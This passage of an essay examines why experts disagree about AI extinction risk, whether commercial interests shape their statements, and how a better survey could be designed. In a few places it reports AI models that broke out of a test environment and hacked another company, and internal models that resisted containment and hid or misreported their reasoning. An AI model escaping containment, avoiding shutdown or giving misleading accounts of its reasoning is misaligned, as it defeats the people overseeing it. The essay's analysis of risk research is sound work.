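The event would reassure her greatly, but she doesn't expect it, so the likeliest result is a small increase in her estimate.

One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while the other side would be reassured if evaluators didn't make it. But even this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Near-term economic effects, though often discussed, hardly mattered as a crux.

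The groups agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to move far beyond human abilities sooner and to develop dangerous goals more often. The sceptics thought killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's response.

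The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%. That gap is still large, though the ratio is much smaller than for existential catastrophe.

People who gave low estimates were sometimes still concerned. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy. Some of the disagreement about probabilities may therefore have little effect on what people want governments to do.

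### Three rounds with 272 experts

The two earlier projects encouraged people to persuade each other. In a Delphi study, participants revise their answers over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most famous participant, and repeated rounds are meant to clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Their 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. For severity, each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level includes both threats to humanity's existence and much smaller disasters, so the ratings can't give a probability of extinction.

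When all the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, their choices were widely spread. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received 12.5% on average, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

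The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. For these questions, consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a minimum share to match the median exactly. The paper gives that minimum as 60% in one place and 50% in another. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the standard for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the rule itself, because if the median is the highest point on the scale, about half of the experts must already have chosen that point.

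There was no such test for severity, where the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. In their comments, some thought AI that pursues its own goals was unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic", and others considered it implausible with current types of AI.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far ratings moved between rounds, so their results don't show whether the feedback reduced disagreement. Someone could calculate this from the public data, but the result would need careful interpretation. The later questionnaires were prefilled with each expert's earlier answers, which makes it easy to leave them unchanged. Also, 58 of the 272 experts didn't complete all three rounds. If those with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the group would look more united even if nobody changed their mind.

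### Facts, forecasts and values

All these projects needed experts to take part. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) instead used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition. The study then compared optimists' premises with pessimists' to find where they clashed.

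The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classified 82% as reaching incompatible conclusions. The table covers root disagreements, which don't depend on another disagreement in the same pair.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
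| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers mostly accepted each other's facts but disagreed about what would follow from them. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and thinks many well-behaved AIs could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

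The small share for values is not very surprising, because hardly anyone argues that human extinction would be fine. People may still disagree about how much progress to give up for safety. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgments, and they may have missed others.

The sample is also narrow. One host chose the guests, and people who do well on a three-hour podcast may not argue like other researchers. What they said in public may differ from the reasons that convinced them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is reassuring, but they compared the arguments with summaries generated by language models. They didn't check the later step, in which the models labelled which premises clashed.

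Koçak and colleagues used a completely different method from the adversarial collaboration but reached much the same conclusion, that the two sides have different expectations about how AI will behave and whether people could recover from a mistake.

### Poor questions or different worldviews?

Better questions would remove some of the disagreement. A person who includes an AI takeover in "catastrophe" and one who doesn't will give different numbers even if they expect the same future. Estimates far below 1% are especially unreliable because the wording of questions about rare events can change them by orders of magnitude, so the difference between one sceptic's 0.1% and another's 0.0001% may not mean much.

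But poor elicitation is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. They answered the same carefully defined question and had eight weeks to clear up misunderstandings. They also disagreed when the answer was a date, where people's trouble with small percentages can't be the cause. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

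Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to worldviews that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and the two groups disagree about which one applies. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting.

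This looks like a real difference in worldview, though people may not have reached their views independently. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind is a sign of new evidence. But it also means that 11 similar answers may reflect far fewer than 11 independent judgments.

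The organisers also chose people with firm, opposing views, who are probably harder to persuade than most. A researcher who answered 5% in a survey after a minute's thought might change that answer after one good conversation. We therefore can't assume that the wide spread of answers in the large surveys would remain after eight weeks of argument.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds more than theory would. OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, which is a step towards copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, though not the same thing. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether this kind of evidence changes their minds more than argument did.

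## Do commercial and professional interests distort what experts say?

A survey can record only what experts are willing to say, and many AI experts own shares, earn salaries or apply for grants that depend on what people believe about AI. Sceptics accuse AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise them, while other critics accuse the companies of playing the danger down to avoid regulation. The usual comparison is with the tobacco and oil industries, because their internal papers later became public and outsiders could check what the companies had believed.

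### How two industries manufactured doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had just reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice caused tumours. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they announced a committee to fund research.

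That committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave money to real scientists for more than four decades. According to *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes, who made the 2004 count of climate abstracts, and her fellow historian Erik Conway, many grants went to research on other possible causes of disease. The companies could then always point to open questions and didn't need to prove that smoking was safe. The funding also gained them friendly experts who could testify in court. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product", calling it the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind.

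Some people inside the tobacco industry knew of evidence that smoking was harmful before the advertisement ran. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

Fossil-fuel groups later used similar methods and some of the same people. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a programme for R.J. Reynolds that gave $45 million to medical researchers between 1979 and 1985. He went on to dispute climate science and wrote the letter that accompanied the Oregon Petition. Oreskes and Conway describe how Seitz and a few other prominent physicists challenged the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming, although they had done almost no original research on these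 subjects.

In 1995, technical advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, wrote in an internal paper that the potential human effect on climate was well established and "cannot be denied", but the coalition kept telling the public that the science was unsettled. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit five scientists who were new to the climate debate and train them to speak to the press.

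### What should an outsider look for?

These campaigns left three kinds of evidence, which aren't equally useful: hidden funding, dissent by people outside their own fields, and private documents that contradict public claims. The cigarette companies announced their research committee in the newspapers and hid only its purpose, so checking who paid for it would have revealed little. An outsider to a field can also be right, as the meteorologist Alfred Wegener was when he proposed that continents move.

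Private documents are the best evidence, because they can distinguish people who misled the public from people who were honestly wrong. They can also expose a company that manufactured alarm rather than reassurance, because its staff would express fear in public but not in private.

### Who gains from alarm?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge that AI companies profit from talk of extinction. The first is that it advertises their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of useful work such as accounting. The second is that it distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which big companies want rules that only they can afford. A compulsory $5 million audit would hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in revenue, but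 it would put a start-up with $4 million out of business.

The columnist Timothy Carney considers "regulatory capture" too weak a term. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he describes big business as the father of the proposed regulations.

Alexander calls all three stories clearly false, and his best evidence is the timing. Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, in a 62-page recorded debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He can't have invented the fear to sell Anthropic's products. But he can still choose when and how much to talk about it, and a sincere fear may also be good for business.

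Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside is weaker. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad, depending on the wording. Alexander says most of the 2024 researchers were academics with no company affiliation, so the result is good evidence that people without a stake in the companies are worried too. But he gives no matching figure for company staff, so it doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried.

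He also counts Geoffrey Hinton among the independent experts, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. And he mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. That remark hints at the kind of argument from motive that he rejects when sceptics use it.

Warning that AI could cause human extinction is also a risky way to advertise it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a recent poll opposed building data centres rapidly, and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. A company that needs data centres risks adding to this opposition when it says its product might kill people, though the message may appeal more to investors.

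### Who gains from reassurance?

If politicians believe that AI is dangerous, they may require audits, delay new models or stop their development. Any of these would lose companies and their investors money, so they have an interest in playing down the danger. Governments can share this interest. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America can't pause because China won't. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same title as the employees' letter, reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for growing opposition to AI, and that China's government called the companies' appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering".

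The companies' spending on lobbying and elections shows how much they care about the rules. The figures below come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

| Who | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
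|---|---|---|---|
| 11 technology and AI companies, with their trade associations | January–March | $20 million | Issue One |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million, nearly triple the earlier level | digi.no |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million, nearly double the earlier level | digi.no |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million | digi.no |
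| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | Gold |

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two labs together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta spent slightly more in three months than the two labs together spent in six. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) describes a further jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

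AI companies, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Some of the money went to "dark money" groups, which don't have to disclose their donors, so some funding may be hidden.

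These totals don't show which message the money supports. Anthropic has funded a group that favours AI safety rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded one that opposes strict state laws. Comparing what a company says with what its lobbyists ask for is more informative. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained to his followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

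If Bores is right about the audits, they count against the simple theory of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted expensive rules to hurt its rivals should have welcomed them. OpenAI might still want a federal rule that suits it better, but the episode fits more easily with the suspicion that companies are happy to discuss danger in general but resist specific obligations.

### Safety organisations, academics and survey teams

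People who warn about AI for a living also have a professional interest in the danger being taken seriously. A nonprofit that exists to prevent extinction would struggle to raise money if its researchers concluded that the danger was negligible, and its staff would have to find other work. Funders can have convictions too. Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of work on AI risk, helped choose what the sceptics read in the eight-week collaboration.

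Academics compete for attention and grants, so researchers who study discrimination by algorithms have reason to resent headlines about extinction, while those who study the control of superintelligence have reason to welcome them. Some pressure also comes from colleagues. One academic feared that raising extinction scenarios could make a person look like a crackpot.

Commentators have audiences to keep and may have ties to the people they cite, though neither makes them wrong. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) blames advertising-funded media for the panic and opens by asking readers for paid subscriptions. Alexander cites the testimony of former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, with whom he co-wrote the AI takeover scenario "AI 2027".

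In response to the charge that her team slants the AI Impacts survey to please its funders, Katja Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to flatter anyone. Much of the money raised specifically for the survey also went to respondents, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it deliberately. This is a good answer to the accusation of deliberate bias, but it is less useful against a subtler effect, in which funders who care about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it. The UCL team has a known position too, since its members object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. Each team's choice of questions reflects what it thinks is important, and readers can correct for that because both teams published their questions.

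### The September 2026 warnings

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His accusation was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of a race, but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would.

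Some people suspected almost at once that the warnings were marketing. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, linked them to a push for new regulation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that sceptics have long seen such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had denied in his posts that this was a "marketing stunt".

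His finances don't fit the charge very well. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. (Stauffer puts his time there at six weeks.) He pointed out that he has nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic share price. He does still own equity in OpenAI, which would become more valuable if fear helped to sell AI and less valuable if it led to a ban. So even if we knew exactly what he owned, we couldn't say whether he would profit from raising alarm without knowing how alarm affects valuations.

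Coxon may gain in other ways. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), the media scholar David Karpf predicted that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon said he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing agency. He surely had more choices after the posts than before them, but he couldn't have counted on these gains. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning in February, his post got about a million views, compared with 169 million for Coxon's within five days.

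Critics also found signs of planning. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. It describes this as an ordinary press embargo. I agree that the timing reveals little, since sincere people also want publicity, but the same post describes claims about money from safety-advocacy fellowships as thin and so far unanswered.

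Evan Hubinger's reply is harder to explain as advertising. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10%, he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, which few companies would choose to say in their marketing. A sceptic could answer that such candour suits the image Anthropic has always sold of itself as the responsible company. That is possible, but a theory that counts both boasts and confessions as advertising would be very hard to disprove.

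Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". These endorsements are not independent of one another. Lichtenberg describes research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others have visibly adopted it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong. The reaction may also have freed people to say what they already thought, and the public record doesn't show who was copying others and who already agreed.

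Interests show more clearly in the remedies people propose. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon, who had left the company Amodei runs, had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei's essay of 12 September said that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress, as paddo points out. Amodei may have good reasons, such as the fear that less careful companies would take the lead. Still, a commercial interest can change what a person thinks should be done about the danger without changing their estimate of it.

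Bode dismisses the warnings on the grounds that the people making them lack the experience and credentials to judge. This objection applies to some extent to Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and not on safety. It applies much less to Hubinger, who leads alignment research. Bode also says they claim software will become conscious, but the dangers Coxon described were hacking, power and loss of control, none of which requires consciousness. Bode suggests that predicting what AI will do to society requires credentials in sociology or history, but most of the people who dismiss the risk lack those too.

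Karpf makes a more serious objection. He thinks the researchers are entirely sincere and that marketing hype is a by-product. In his view, they have talked one another into extreme beliefs inside a close community that supplies their jobs, friends and partners. Members of such a group can all be wrong without anyone lying. Karpf overstates how closed the group is, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their views after long careers elsewhere. But his explanation fits most of the September evidence as well as the account given by the people issuing the warnings does, and finding a financial motive wouldn't help decide between the two.

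### What employees told Axios in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

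OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if this harms its own interests.

The report is about whether particular models are safe to release, and it contains no estimates of extinction risk. An employee could want to withhold a model because it is too good at hacking banks. The sources also chose to talk to a journalist, and some worked outside the two companies. Even if they were all employees, they would be well under 1% of the combined staff, so "many employees" is their impression and not a count.

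The report is still useful as a check on the marketing theory, which predicts that staff will be calmer when they speak anonymously. These sources weren't calmer. Coxon had described the same pattern among company leaders. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If so, they resemble the tobacco industry in expressing more worry in private than in public.

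The two accounts don't fully match, though. Several of the employees in November thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, while Coxon had heard executives express fear. The accounts could both be true of different executives, but they are testimony, which is much weaker evidence than a memo like Teague's. The tobacco papers came out through leaks and lawsuits, and nobody has yet produced a comparable archive showing what AI companies privately believe about extinction.

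### What each explanation predicts

The competing explanations make different predictions about who should sound most worried.

| Comparison | If alarm is marketing | If employers discourage alarm | If people say what they believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous and signed answers | Signed answers are more worried | Anonymous answers are more worried | About the same |
| Current and former staff | Current staff are more worried | Former staff are more worried | About the same, apart from people who quit over the risk |
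| Staff with and without equity | Those with equity are more worried | Those with equity are less worried | About the same among similar staff |

Sincere groupthink of the kind Karpf describes belongs in the last column. These comparisons can detect people who misreport their beliefs, but they can't show whether the beliefs are justified.

People who resign over safety were probably more worried to begin with, so former staff could give higher estimates than current staff even if nobody had discouraged them from speaking. Employees with the most equity tend to be senior or to have joined early, and Coxon had the impression that senior staff worry most. A fair comparison would match people by seniority, job and starting date.

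No published survey seems to have asked staff at the frontier companies for a probability of extinction both by name and anonymously, and the only evidence comparing current and former staff comes from individual cases. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, says more than 10% within a decade. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it, says about 80%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, once gave even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The former employees' numbers are higher, but the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. These are also famous cases, and people become famous in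 this debate partly by giving high numbers.

The closest thing to a comparison by financial interest is between researchers in industry and those in academia. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both groups gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to Grace. This counts against the idea that only people paid by companies are worried. It provides little evidence about whether equity in OpenAI or Anthropic affects answers, because most industry researchers work elsewhere.

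Comparing the same person's views before and after they acquire a commercial or professional interest avoids many of these problems. Amodei's 2013 debate allows such a comparison, and his concern clearly predates his shares. Researchers could look for similar records from other founders, investors and prominent sceptics, and would learn most from people whose views changed shortly after their income changed.

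### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

A motive is a reason to trust someone's word less, which is different from a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is serious. A disinterested expert would warn you 80% of the time if it were serious and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise your estimate to about 31%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

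A salesman who profits from fear might warn you 90% of the time if a danger were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't. If you had put the chance of serious danger at 10%, his warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If his motive made him equally likely to warn you either way, his warning would be worthless as evidence and you should stay at 10%. His warning would be evidence against the danger only if he were less likely to give it when the danger was real.

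The same applies to people who dispute a danger. In 2015 the New York Times reported that Willie Soon, who co-wrote the 0.3% reanalysis of Cook's climate data, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests and had not disclosed it in at least 11 papers. Soon said that money had never motivated his research. The 0.3% figure is a poor measure of consensus regardless of his funding.

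Motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone who distrusted the cigarette companies could look at smokers' death rates, but the most important evidence about unreleased AI models is inside the companies that built them. The public therefore has to rely on employees, former employees and executives, all of whom have something at stake. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. If the company keeps that promise and lets them publish what they find, people without shares in Anthropic will be able to check some of what its staff have said.

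## How should a better study be designed?

A better study would combine steps that survey teams have mostly tried one at a time. The order of the steps matters because a threshold for "worried", for example, is much less useful if the organisers set it after seeing the answers.

### Fix the propositions in advance

Before inviting anyone, the organisers should publish the exact questions, the main summary statistic they will report and how they will count "don't know" answers.

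Vague words can make the answers to a question hard to interpret. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A reader commenting on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by a member of the team, pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. Respondents also had very different catastrophes in mind. The 36% therefore can't be turned into a probability.

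The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey with a much clearer question. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, and 40% of them put it at 5% or more. This threshold is still far from extinction, since 10 million people are about 0.1% of humanity. On a separate question, 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control.

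A study of extinction risk should separate the two outcomes in the same way. Its core could be five questions, each asking for a probability:

| Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of all humans | End of 2050 | None |
| AI causes the death of all humans | End of 2100 | None |
| People permanently lose control of their future because of AI, but some are alive at the deadline | End of 2100 | None |
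| AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | End of 2050 | None |
| AI causes the death of all humans | End of 2100 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2050 |

The second and third outcomes can't both happen, so the organisers can add a respondent's two answers and compare the total with answers to AI Impacts' joint question. They also need to say what "causes" covers, such as whether it includes a case where a dictator uses an obedient AI to kill everyone.

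The last two questions address Thomas Dietterich's complaint about having to assume that such machines will exist. Someone who doubts that they will can say so in the fourth answer and still complete the survey. For example, a researcher who gives such AI a 20% chance by 2050, and extinction a 10% chance if it arrives, sees a 2% risk from it. Another might also estimate 2% but be sure that the machines will come and fairly confident that people can control them. Different evidence would change each researcher's estimate.

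The study should also ask what level of risk people would accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 61% of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level they considered acceptable put the risk at or above that level. This comparison is closer to what a government needs to know than the probability alone.

### Sample several groups and report them separately

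No single profession has all the relevant knowledge, so the organisers should draw random samples from several groups. These could be authors at the main machine-learning conferences, authors at the AI ethics conferences, technical staff at frontier companies, AI safety researchers, specialists in biology and security, and experienced forecasters.

Readers learn more from separate results for each group than from a pooled average, which would depend on how many people the organisers took from each group. Suppose 40% of machine-learning authors, 75% of safety researchers and 15% of security specialists give extinction at least a 10% chance. Pooling equal samples from the three groups would give 43%. If the groups had 20,000, 1,000 and 5,000 members, weighting them by size would give 37%. Neither average is the view of "AI experts" as a whole.

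A smaller sample would also let the organisers put more effort into getting each person to answer. If 75% of 2,000 randomly chosen authors answer and 40% of those are worried, the share of all 2,000 who are worried must be between 30% and 55%, whatever the others think. If 15% of 20,000 answer and 40% of those are worried, there are twice as many answers, but the range is 6% to 91%.

A better study should not recruit participants through open advertising. Michael and colleagues defined a clear target group, the 6,323 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, but recruited largely through social media and mailing lists. Only 327 people in this group responded, about 5%. More than a third of these respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association.

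Company staff are the hardest group to sample, because no public list of them exists. A company could give its staff list to an outside survey firm, which would choose whom to survey and never tell the company who answered. If a company refused, the organisers should report the refusal and leave its row in the results blank. Filling the gap with volunteers would bring back the self-selection problem of open letters.

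### Have opponents write the questionnaire together

Researchers who worry about extinction and researchers who don't should write the questions jointly. Either side could veto a question as leading, as long as it proposed a replacement. Each side would also write down the result it expected before the survey opened, which would make it harder for a side that predicted wrongly to blame biased questions afterwards. It would be very useful to have someone who shares Dietterich's objections to the 2023 survey help draft the questions.

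The draft then needs testing on people who did not help write it. Grace describes asking test respondents to explain aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the AI Impacts survey. Michael and colleagues ran six pilots with about 26 people and asked them which questions seemed leading and what might make them stop answering. Testing also has risks. The pilot participants pushed the team towards statements that sounded more controversial, which is partly why some of the final questions said "plausible" and others "likely".

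Once the two sides agree on the substance, they can settle many arguments about format by randomising it. Half of the respondents would answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X". Separate random splits would decide who gets the extinction questions early or late, and who gets the joint wording or separate questions. With 1,000 respondents, each of the eight resulting versions would go to only about 125 people, but each comparison would use everyone, about 500 against 500. A difference of more than about six percentage points in the share of worried people would be unlikely to arise by chance. Response scales have shifted the public's answers by several orders of magnitude, so randomising the format would be one of the most valuable parts of the study.

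Respondents should give a probability and explain it in a sentence or two. Two people who can't see the probabilities should then sort the explanations independently and publish how often they agreed. Respondents could also say which step in the argument they doubt most, such as whether very capable AI will arrive, whether it will escape control, or whether it could kill everyone.

The organisers should publish the data, the names of the funders and what each funder was allowed to decide. The data should include respondents' financial interests in broad bands. Removing names isn't enough to make such data anonymous, because a given company may have only one person who leads an alignment team. The public file would need broader categories, and an independent analyst would run the more detailed comparisons.

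### Follow up the people who didn't answer

The best way to find out what non-respondents think is to choose some of them at random and try much harder to reach them. Grace accepts that paying some people much more than $50 could help measure non-response bias.

Suppose the organisers invite 20,000 researchers and 15% answer. Of these 3,000 people, 40% give extinction at least a 10% chance. The organisers then pick 400 of the 17,000 non-respondents at random and offer them $500 each to answer. 240 do, and only 20% of them give extinction at least a 10% chance.

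The respondents to the first round represent 15% of the researchers, and the 240 stand in for the other 85%. The estimate for the whole list is therefore

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.06 + 0.17 = 23%.

The 240 answers must count for much more than their number because they represent 17,000 people. Pooling all the answers equally would ignore this and wrongly give 1,248 worried people out of 3,240, or 39%. By the selection formula used earlier, the drop from 40% to 23% means that worried researchers were about 2.2 times as likely as the others to answer the first invitation.

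The 23% still assumes that the 160 people who ignored both offers have similar views to the 240 who accepted the second. To drop that assumption, the organisers can count all 160 first as unworried and then as worried:

| | If none of the 160 are worried | If all of the 160 are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people among the 400 | 48 (12%) | 208 (52%) |
| Contribution of non-respondents (85% of the list) | 10.2 points | 44.2 points |
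| Contribution of first-round respondents | 6 points | 6 points |
| Share of the whole list | 16% | 50% |

Before the follow-up, the range was 6% to 91%. The answers of 240 people therefore cut its width from 85 points to 34.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, because a different random 400 would have given somewhat different results. With 240 answers, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points at the 95% confidence level. Because that figure has 85% of the weight in the 23% estimate, the estimate has a margin of about four points, which gives a range of 19% to 27%. The wider range of 16–50% becomes about 13–54%.

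Extra money is better spent on persuading more of the same 400 people to answer than on following up another 400. A larger follow-up would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty about people who refuse twice. If 320 of the 400 answered instead of 240, with the same 20% worried, the range without assumptions would shrink to 20–37%.

Money may not be enough to persuade them. The AI Impacts team once tried offering $100, and if anything it lowered the response rate. In 2024 Grace included a link where people could explain why they declined, but only twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. A phone call or a two-question version of the survey might work better, and the organisers could try different approaches on random subsets of the 400.

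High pay could also change the answers themselves, for instance by making people think harder. To check this, the organisers could offer $500 to a small random group in the first round. If that group's answers differed from those of people paid $50, the follow-up would need a correction or at least a warning.

### Getting candid answers

Reaching people doesn't help much if they hide what they think. Academics may fear looking foolish for taking extinction risk seriously, and people at AI safety organisations may have the same fear about doubting it.

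Anonymity is the simplest protection, but the follow-up requires the organisers to know who has answered. They can keep two separate files, one recording which personal links have been used and the other storing the answers without names. Company staff should also be able to answer from a private device, since an employer can monitor a work account.

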